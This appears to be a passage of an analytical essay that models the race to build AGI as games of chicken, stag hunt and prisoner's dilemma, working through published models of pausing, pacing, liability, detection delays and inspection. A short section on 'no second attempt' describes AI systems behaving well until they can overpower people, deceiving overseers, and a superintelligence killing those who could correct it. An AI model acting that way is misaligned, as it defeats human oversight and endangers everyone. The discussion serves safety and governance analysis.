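In chicken, a developer has one reason to understate the risk and another to overstate it. If it privately puts p2 at 25%, it may gain by appearing to put it at 5%. Racing would be dominant for a developer that believed the lower figure, so a frightened rival would expect it to race and would give way.

A developer may also overstate the danger if its rival is too confident. A rival that puts p2 below 15.6% will race whatever the developer does, and a warning might raise its estimate. But a warning about AI in general would not be enough. If the rival comes to believe that the risk is 20% whether one developer races or two, it is in a stag hunt and will still race against a racer. The developer therefore has to warn that the race itself would be very dangerous, while still appearing determined to race.

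That looks a lot like what AI companies have been saying and doing, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say and do the same things. Claims that stopping is impossible also fit both games. The forum post quotes Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes a slowdown, as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." A developer in a prisoner's dilemma who said this would be explaining its behavior, but a developer in chicken could also be making a threat.

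Outsiders suspect the companies of exaggerating. Many people became "deeply suspicious of ulterior motives" when the companies' leaders called for a slowdown and for government help with antitrust law in September 2026, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). After further proposals in November, one commenter accused OpenAI of wanting everybody to slow down so that its own models would look less bad, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Chicken suggests a different accusation, that a company wants its rival to stop so that it can carry on alone, whereas a company that is behind may want a joint slowdown. Statements alone can't show which motive a company has, since a company with either motive can easily make them, so an observer would need to look for costly signals.

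### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to give way if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first. It would then "stop competing with and start assisting this project", because it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but one possible trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

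In this reasoning, as in chicken, a second racer adds danger. But the promise would be a foolish move in chicken. A rival that is sure OpenAI will give way gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing, so it races.

The charter suggests instead that OpenAI did not much care who won. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. If L is as high as W, pausing alone is worth as much as racing alone, and any added danger is a reason to give way. It is then worse for both developers to pause than for one to build. The game is no longer chicken, since the two would only have to agree on which of them should go ahead. But the promise covers only rivals whose values OpenAI trusts, by its own judgment, and a game of chicken is more likely with a rival it distrusts.

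The clause came up in a 2019 forum exchange about two teams that keep accepting more risk to get ahead. One participant thought that both would end up abandoning caution. Another replied that if the teams had reached risks of 99% and 98%, the one taking the greater risk should drop out, so that the other could slow down and finish at a risk of about 1%. With W = 10, L = −10 and D = 90, dropping out would be worth −10.8, compared with −89 for winning at a risk of 99%. The first participant accepted this, but pointed out that the result was something like chicken, because each team would want the other to drop out first. By the formula above, dropping out becomes the better choice when the risk of a joint race passes 12%, provided that the remaining team does slow down.

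It is unclear how far the promise still binds OpenAI. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the company's 2025 restructuring, lists the promise as surviving along with the rest of the charter. But the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is closer to a joint pause. The promise also applies only if another developer is ahead, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had overtaken Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*.

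OpenAI's view of competition seems to have changed too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his colleagues write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If they are right, a second racer may make concentrated power less likely even as it adds to the danger from racing.

A month earlier, Altman had described three possible endgames to his employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), lists them as an international inspectorate, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. He preferred the first and opposed the third, but said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to agree. If he meant it, this is evidence that the race is not a game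 of chicken, because in chicken a developer that expects its rivals to keep racing has a reason to stop. Someone playing chicken would say the same thing, although Altman was speaking to his own staff.

### Speeds between racing and pausing

Developers can choose among many speeds, while a driver in a game of chicken can only swerve or drive on. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, and in one week that August it cut the computing power for its Astra-class models by 59.2%, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI gave its other models 17.2% more computing power, which offset about 85% of the cut. In November, Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks.

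Suppose each developer can choose any speed, its chance of winning is its share of their combined speed, and the risk of catastrophe, p, rises in proportion to the combined speed. If L = −W, the only equilibrium is for both to go at the same speed, at which going slightly faster would raise a developer's expected winnings and expected harm by the same amount. This happens when (1 − p)W = pD, so the risk is W/(W + D), or 10% in the example.

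Neither developer gives way. Both would gain if both halved their speed, because the risk would fall to 5% and their odds of winning would stay the same, but a developer that halved its speed alone would be worse off. This makes the race much more like a prisoner's dilemma than a game of chicken. Brinkmanship also fails, because although a developer that visibly commits to a higher speed makes its rival slow down, the added risk outweighs the better odds of winning.

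*A Theory of International AI Coordination* gives a related reason to expect chicken to be rare. A game of chicken is over in an instant, while developers of a technology have continuous opportunities to coordinate. Its example of chicken is therefore set late in the race, when two states have each built a superintelligence but not yet released it, and do not know whether it will be harmful.

Chicken is still possible when choices are gradual. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, on which a player might slip, rather than as the edge of a cliff. If the risk from AI rises slowly and then sharply, two developers close to the sharp rise are playing something like chicken. That rise might come when AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that no company should rush into this, and has proposed that developers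 wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. According to InfoQ, Anthropic is starting with a wait of 14 days.

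## When building first can kill the builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think racing will almost certainly end in catastrophe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everybody on Earth, because no developer knows how to make such a system do what its operators intend. If they are right, a developer would gain nothing by winning the race, because its own staff would die along with everyone else.

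In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a country that understood the danger would have "no incentive" to rush ahead, and would want to sign a treaty banning development and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win.

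They think that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble. In the simple model, a state need not be reckless to take it, because at a risk of 5%, racing alone is better than a joint pause unless a catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Their disagreement with those who expect cheating is therefore only partly about how states behave, and much of it is about the size of the risk.

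### A tie at certainty

Suppose p1 and p2 are both 100%. In the running example, each developer then gets −90 if either races and 0 if both pause. A developer does better by pausing if its rival pauses, but gets −90 whatever it does if its rival races. Pausing is therefore only weakly dominant. Both racing is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither developer can improve its own outcome by pausing alone.

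A small cost or profit can break such a tie. If racing costs money and earns nothing before the end, a developer prefers to pause. If racing earns a profit of 1 before the end, a developer whose rival is racing prefers to race too, and the game is a stag hunt again. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this argument to a cynic, who says that people expect someone else to build it anyway and might as well get rich first. They consider it only part of the explanation. The argument also requires extreme pessimism about the rival, because with a profit of 1 and a loss of 90, pausing is better as soon as the chance that the rival will pause exceeds one in 90.

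When a catastrophe is nearly certain, the best reply to a racing rival depends on whether the loser's system can also cause one. Suppose each system has a 99% chance of ruining everyone. If only the winner's system matters, both racing is worth −89.1 to a developer and pausing alone is worth −89.2, so it does slightly better to race. If both systems matter and fail independently, both racing is worth almost exactly −90, and pausing is strictly dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does.

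Pausing can also be strictly dominant at much lower risks, as in the harmony row of the first table, where the risk is 50% if one developer races and 90% if both do. Two independent systems with a 50% risk each would produce a joint risk of only 75%, so the 90% reflects an assumption that competition also makes each system more dangerous. But with these payoffs and a 50% risk when one developer races, any joint risk above about 56% makes pausing strictly dominant.

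A developer that considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe is an exception, as it is in chicken. At these risks, it would keep to a joint pause, but it would still race if its rival raced.

If pausing is dominant but the rival insists on building, only stopping the rival helps. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares call for monitoring, enforcement and, if necessary, military force, even though they think leaders who understood the threat would not want to cheat. Some leader may believe the 5% figure and so face a prisoner's dilemma. A credible threat from a coalition of major powers could change his payoffs even if no argument changed his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

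### No second attempt

Companies usually find out that a product is dangerous when it fails, and then fix it. Yudkowsky has long argued that this will not work for superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares correcting a superintelligence to repairing a space probe. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and the engineers never regained contact. They had planned for mistakes, but this one destroyed their means of correcting it. A superintelligence that killed the people who could repair it would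 also leave no way to correct the mistake.

Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky argues that these differ in the most important way, because they cannot overpower people. A weaker AI that reasons correctly will know this, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could overpower them, just as lending a man ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust him with a billion.

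Other researchers are more hopeful. In the comments on the post, a reader quotes Paul Christiano, who expects trial and error to teach developers a lot about controlling AI, and Sam Marks, who thinks that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, so the dispute is over whether they can learn enough. Experiments can only partly settle this. They can show how well a safety method that worked on one generation of models works on the next, but nobody can safely test the last step, to a system that could kill everyone.

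A developer that underestimates the risk may therefore never discover which game it was in, and only evidence that arrives beforehand can help. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, writing in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that warning signs don't help people who don't know how to respond, and that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to those they have had. But a company that doesn't know how to fix a problem can still slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with some of their training in 2026.

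### How the size of the loss can cancel out

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, most directly challenges the idea that a great enough danger will stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Tan (2026) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals deploy AGI. He models two states, but the same algebra would apply to two firms.

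The first state to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI if it is safe, S is the share of that value that goes to the follower, and I is what the leader spends. D is again the loss in a catastrophe and p its probability. (Tan writes π for the probability that the AGI is safe, which is 1 − p.) The payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I
- follower: (1 − p)SV − pD

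A state would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is greater than the second. The expected loss from a catastrophe, pD, is in both, so it cancels. As long as the follower's share is less than half, what remains is

V > I / ((1 − p)(1 − 2S))

Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. It does not contain D. He then asks when the leader can expect to gain anything by deploying, and sets its payoff above zero:

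V > (I + pD) / ((1 − p)(1 − S))

This is the survival threshold, and it does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". In it, a state expects deploying AGI to leave it worse off, but deploys anyway because it expects coming second to be even worse.

For example, if p is 20%, D is 90, I is 4 and S is 0, the preemption threshold is 5 and the survival threshold is 27.5. If AGI is worth 10, the leader can expect −14 and the follower −18, so each state tries to be first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, raising D to 900, the leader could expect −176 and the follower −180, so leading would still be better by 4. The preemption threshold would still be 5, but the survival threshold would rise to 230.

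Tan makes two algebra mistakes, neither of which undermines the result. First, he writes the size of the suicide region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, a difference that falls as D rises. The subtraction should be reversed, and the region then widens with D, as he says it does. If the follower gets no share, the width is pD/(1 − p), so the region exists for any positive loss, provided that catastrophe is possible. Second, his condition for the region's existence depends on V, although neither threshold does. The correct condition is D > SI/(p(1 − 2S)).

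The probability of catastrophe, unlike its size, affects whether leading is better than following, because the leader gets the prize only if the AGI is safe. With V at 10 and I at 4, leading is worse than following once p is above 60%. If catastrophe is certain, the leader spends 4 and dies with the follower. Tan's model therefore implies, as Yudkowsky and Soares also hold, that nobody who knew AGI was certain to be fatal would deploy it.

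This also weakens Tan's argument about warning shots, which are limited disasters that might frighten states into caution. He expects them to have little effect because they would raise the players' estimates of D, which cancels out. But an accident could just as well convince people that AGI is more likely to fail, and a higher p raises the preemption threshold.

### Whether the rival will build anyway

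Tan thinks deterrence worked for nuclear weapons, which also threaten everyone, but will fail for AGI. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive because its rival fears retaliation, so the payoff from waiting is about 0. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state must hope to gain before it strikes. With AGI, the loser can't retaliate against a successful leader, and waiting gives no protection against a leader that fails. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

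However, the formula he derives for a nuclear first strike has the same form as his survival threshold for AGI when the follower gets no share. The results differ because he assumes that a state that waits faces a rival that also waits in the nuclear case, but a rival that deploys in the AGI case. A nuclear state that was sure of being attacked would not value waiting at 0 either. For this reason, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models the decision to use nuclear weapons as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold its fire if the other does, but would rather strike first than wait for a certain attack.

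Tan's AGI model has no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys, which Nicholson's memorandum about the Seistan railway also leaves out. Tan omits it deliberately because he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. To add this case, suppose each state gets 0 if both pause and has an even chance of becoming the leader if both race. With p, D, I and S as before, the value of AGI then determines which game the states are playing.

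| V | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −18.8 | 0 | −18.4 | −18 | Harmony |
| 10 | −14 | 0 | −16 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | −4 | −18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 26 | 0 | 4 | −18 | Deadlock |

Tan's suicide region, which runs from 5 to 27.5 here, is a stag hunt, so a wider region helps anyone who wants an agreement. If D rises from 90 to 900, a state that values AGI at 40 moves from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and no longer wants to break a joint pause.

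A greater loss also reduces how much a state must trust its rival before pausing makes sense. With V at 10 and D at 90, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 12.5% likely to pause. With D at 900, the threshold falls to about 1.1%. The size of the loss is irrelevant only to a state that sees no chance of its rival pausing.

Tan describes coming second as a loss of sovereignty, but in his model the follower gets nothing if the AGI is safe. Payoffs that matched his description would raise the trust required, from 12.5% to 73% if defeat were as bad as a catastrophe.

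The model of Abraham and colleagues contains both comparisons. In the earlier example, the shared cost c was 30. If c rises to 300, a country whose rival is accelerating still gains 18 by accelerating too, because the cost cancels out, as in Tan's argument. But if the rival is going slowly, the loss from accelerating alone rises from 12 to 282, because the country could have prevented the cost and so all of it counts.

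The cancellation also depends on the rival's AGI being equally dangerous whether or not the state races. Tan assumes that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. A rival under less pressure might spend longer on it, so holding back could reduce the danger even if the rival still deployed. With V at 10 and D at 90, a state does better to wait if waiting would cut the rival's risk of failure from 20% to below 15.6%, which under Tan's formula takes about 16% more research time. With D at 900, a cut of half a percentage point would be enough. By the same reasoning, a state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra motive to race, which Tan calls the saviour premium.

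Tan's assumption fits best in the last days of a race, when a rival has finished a system and is about to release it. It fits less well while both sides have months of work ahead and can watch each other's progress. Katzke and Futerman share his view of the prize but find a trust dilemma, because they treat the rival's choice as open. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

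### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, so he looks for ways to change them. His benchmark is a planner who adds the two states' payoffs and so counts D twice. If the follower gets no share, the planner would deploy AGI only if V exceeded (I + 2pD)/(1 − p), which is 50 in the example. Above this threshold, the prisoner's dilemma in the table also becomes deadlock, because both states prefer the race to a joint pause.

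One remedy is a penalty that does not cancel because only the leader pays it. If the leader forfeits 2D, or 180 in the example, when its AGI proves unsafe, the preemption threshold reaches the planner's. Tan proposes that the leader put up the money before deployment, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and that nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. He argues that smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

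To avoid having to collect after the event, he would have the leader lose its deposit for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. In his formula, however, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI fails. If a state were sure to lose the money for deploying without a certificate, the required deposit would be 2pD, or 36 instead of 180. On the other hand, the planner counts only the two players' losses. If the players are firms, this leaves out almost all the victims of a catastrophe, and a deposit that covered them would have to be far larger.

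His other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, a developer that succeeded would have to pass on part of its gains. The suicide region disappears, and the preemption threshold reaches the planner's, when the follower's share is

S = pD / (I + 2pD)

This is 45% in the example and 49.5% if D is 900, so the winner must give up almost half of the prize when the possible loss is very large. That is hard to reconcile with Tan's premise that the winner will dominate the loser completely, because a state with that much power could refuse to share the prize, and its rival would know this beforehand. A promise between two firms is more credible if their government can still enforce it after one of them has won.

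Tan also considers inspections. If they show that a rival is far from being able to deploy AGI, the leader can stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. But as the leader gets close, the trailing state learns from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, so that a state that learns it is behind has less reason to rush.

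## Repeated moves, detection and the threat of renewed racing

In the games so far, each player moves once. Real developers decide every few months how large a model to train next, and each sees some of what its rivals have done. A developer that breaks a joint pause may therefore gain at first and lose later, when its rivals start racing too. Whether this threat deters it depends on how soon the rivals find out and whether there is still a race to resume.

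Repeating the game does not help sustain cooperation if both players know when it will end. In Flood and Dresher's 100-round experiment, both players knew which round was the last. No rounds follow round 100, so each player does best to defect in it. Both can foresee this in round 99, so cooperating then brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

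If nobody knows which round will be the last, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. This result is called the folk theorem. The simplest such threat is the grim trigger, under which a player pauses until its rival races once, then races forever. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 5% risk, if the players receive the payoffs again every round, a developer that breaks the pause gets 5 once and −4.5 in every later round, instead of 0 throughout. The threat deters it if the chance of another round is at least 10/19, or about 53%.

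This model fits a race to AGI badly. The payoff of 5 is an average of two outcomes, winning outright and ruining everyone, and there is no next round after either. A developer that expects to win before its rivals can react has no reason to fear their reaction.

### When AGI may arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues build this difficulty into a repeated version of their model. The payoffs A and B for coming first and second, the slower country's chance x of coming first and the shared cost c are as before. In each round, AGI arrives with probability h (1 − p in their notation) and ends the game. In a round without AGI, each country collects an interim return from its weaker systems. This return is u if both pause, v for a country that races alone, and z if both race.

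They first suppose that each country chooses a speed at the start and keeps to it. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses if

h × (G − c) < (1 − h) × (u − v)

where G is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from being more likely to come first. In the earlier example G was 18, and with c at 10 the single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, pausing must earn at least 2 more per round than racing alone. That is hard to believe of companies, since the faster developer usually has the better product to sell.

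The grim trigger makes cooperation much easier. Pausing is now better if

c + (u − z)(1 − h)/h > hG + (1 − h)(v − z)

With no interim returns, this reduces to c > hG, or 10 > 18h, so the pause holds as long as AGI is less than about 56% likely to arrive in the next round. The cheat has a head start for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too. It gains 18 only if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses 10 whenever AGI arrives. If h is 20%, the threat still deters cheating even when racing alone brings in up to 8 more per round than pausing.

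A round in this model is the time a rival takes to notice cheating and respond, so slow detection makes h larger. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given month, h passes 56% when noticing and responding take about 16 months. Abraham and colleagues likewise argue that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival has stopped cooperating.

They keep h constant and leave a changing h to others as an extension, though it could matter a great deal. Suppose both countries know a date by which AGI is certain to have arrived. In the last round they play the single-round game, and with c at 10 both accelerate. In the round before, pausing cannot prevent the coming race, so the choice again depends on whether 18 exceeds 10, and both accelerate. By backward induction, both accelerate in every earlier round too, so the pause never starts. With c at 30 the pause would survive, because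 the single-round game is already a stag hunt. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which people usually regard as an obstacle to planning, therefore helps to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated play can also make matters worse. In Root's model of the United States and China, even the single-round game ends in mutual sabotage. Repetition, "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of preemptive strikes each add to the instability.

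### A race with no finishing line

Drew Fudenberg, an MIT economist who helped prove a standard version of the folk theorem in 1986, and Andrew Koh, an economist at Columbia, drop the prize that ends the game and let firms earn profits continuously. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), takes up the call that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September 2026 for pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. They ask whether two firms that care only about profit would pace without a government to make them.

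At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

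A firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

If both pace along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. Per unit of current profit, each firm is then worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

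If both race and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, each is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing together instead of pacing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and λ to the risk of losing them. Joint pacing is therefore worth more if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make the race equally costly.

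A second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm is in the lead, it controls the frontier, and by slowing to g it can avoid the danger until the rival catches up. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α, more than in the first comparison, because its rival does not slow down with it. The two cutoffs produce three regions:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not
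- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not

These results assume that firms respond only to both firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not to who cheated in the past. In the lowest region both firms prefer the race, so the game is a deadlock. The middle region resembles a stag hunt. No prisoner's dilemma arises, because each firm sees the other's speed at once and can match it, so neither can race alone long enough to profit.

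Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region between them. One firm is exactly on the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If both race, the leader is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448, per unit of its current profit.

Suppose the leader slows to 0.5 instead. Its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, and the leader's profits stay flat over that period and are worth 0.1504. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader races too, the leader's later profits are worth 0.1892 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than if the leader had raced from the start. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the later profits are worth 0.2195 and the total is 0.3699, about 7% more than from racing.

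The table repeats the calculation for a hazard in each region.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing only |

If firms can also respond to past cheating, a grim trigger sustains pacing in the middle region. No threat can sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff, because pacing there gives a firm less than it can always secure by racing. Cooperation between the firms may also endanger everyone else. When the firms are patient enough relative to the gains from progress, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing.

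### What pacing asks of the leader and the follower

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger, since risk depends only on the frontier. It also makes the leader more willing to wait, because the rival will soon catch up. Once they are level, both firms advance only as fast as safety progress allows.

The leader has to make the first move. If it is on the threshold and its lead is small, it paces while its rival gains on it. If it is somewhat above the threshold, it may stop at once or race a little further first, and then wait until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is far behind, it never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

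The window for a joint pause can be short. With the same α, β, r and g and a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms prefer to wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.062 above the threshold. At full speed, they pass that point about 0.12 units of time after crossing the threshold, and both then prefer to keep racing even though the hazard has not changed.

A company that is behind can thus consistently call for pacing while building at full speed, provided that it stops racing when it draws level. The leader's conduct is better evidence of sincerity, but a leader that refuses to slow down may expect its rival to keep racing, as in the 0.3396 case, or may believe that safety is already too far behind.

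### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by assuming that an AI model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and if the rival then races at the same speed, the lead is permanent.

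Keep the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's profits, adjusted for discounting and for the chance of catastrophe, shrink at a rate of r − α + βg + λ, which is 2.4. Once the rival races too, they shrink at 2.9. For a lag of t, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.4t)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4t) / 2.9

Honest pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating is worth the same when e^(−2.4t) is 0.232, which gives a lag of about 0.61. With any longer lag, each firm does better to cheat, though both would be better off if neither did, so the delay alone is enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

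These are units of model time, not years. If a firm discounts profits at 30% a year, r = 3 makes one unit ten years and the tolerable lag six years. But α = 2 then means that a racing firm's own progress adds only about 20% a year to its profits, which is very slow for the AI industry, so the direction of the result is more informative than the number.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
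|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | any |

Firms that think the race is only moderately dangerous can sustain pacing only if they see each other's progress almost immediately, while firms that think it is very dangerous can sustain it despite long delays. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

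Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, work inside the company. A developer that wants its rivals to pace themselves therefore has a selfish reason to open its laboratory to inspection. The case for inspection is probably stronger than the model suggests, because the model assumes that an unreleased system does nothing. A real one can help its makers build the next, so a hidden lead may grow by itself. An unreleased system can also be dangerous before any outsider knows that it exists.

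### When faster detection does harm

Faster detection is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good, with no further risk once both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond the level at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped at that same level, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

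Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In one example, which uses different parameters and a different time unit from those above, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units. If the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium in the example ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so both may overshoot. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

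The harm appears when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each rational firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is also rational and not a fanatic. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, two rational firms can still both stop at the outset, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long and be too dangerous. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, waiting for proof becomes attractive, so each firm waits for the other, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Stopping first and counting on a quick response is worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56.

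An 8% chance can be enough because racing is so dangerous in this example. Better monitoring should come with an agreed stopping date or a promise about who stops first, since otherwise it may only give each side a reason to wait. Much of this also depends on stopping being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a firm can start again, the threat of renewed racing could support an earlier stop or prolong the race beyond the point where both would otherwise have stopped.

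### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A developer that catches its rival cheating must either race too or keep pausing alone. Its threat to resume racing is credible only if it would rather race its rival than pause alone. In chicken it would rather pause alone, so the threat may fail when the race is most dangerous.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In one scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a secret advance by its rival, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. But both countries continue their safety research, and after about six months a race would be survivable enough to make the threat to restart credible. Under Gan's other assumptions, the agreement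 can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

It ends because time to respond runs out. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts after a year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. The leader must detect the programme and restart its own work in less time than that. An inspectorate that needs ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

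Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every attempt. With milder risks, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1 if its rival detects the cheating in time and resumes racing. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the temptation, even though 68% of attempts would succeed. As the time to respond shrinks, countries need more intensive monitoring to maintain the same chance of detection. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, while doubling it means that the agreement never starts.

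Two AI firms with similar computing power would have less time than Gan's countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, inspectors inside a firm may notice a secret training run much sooner than one country would notice another's.

### Why danger restrains one race and not another

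In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a higher hazard favours pacing, while in Tan's model the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out and so deters no one from racing. The results differ mainly because Tan assumes the rival will race, so a state that waits changes who deploys AGI but not whether anyone does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down changes the danger, because the frontier moves only as fast as the leader and the follower responds to what it sees.

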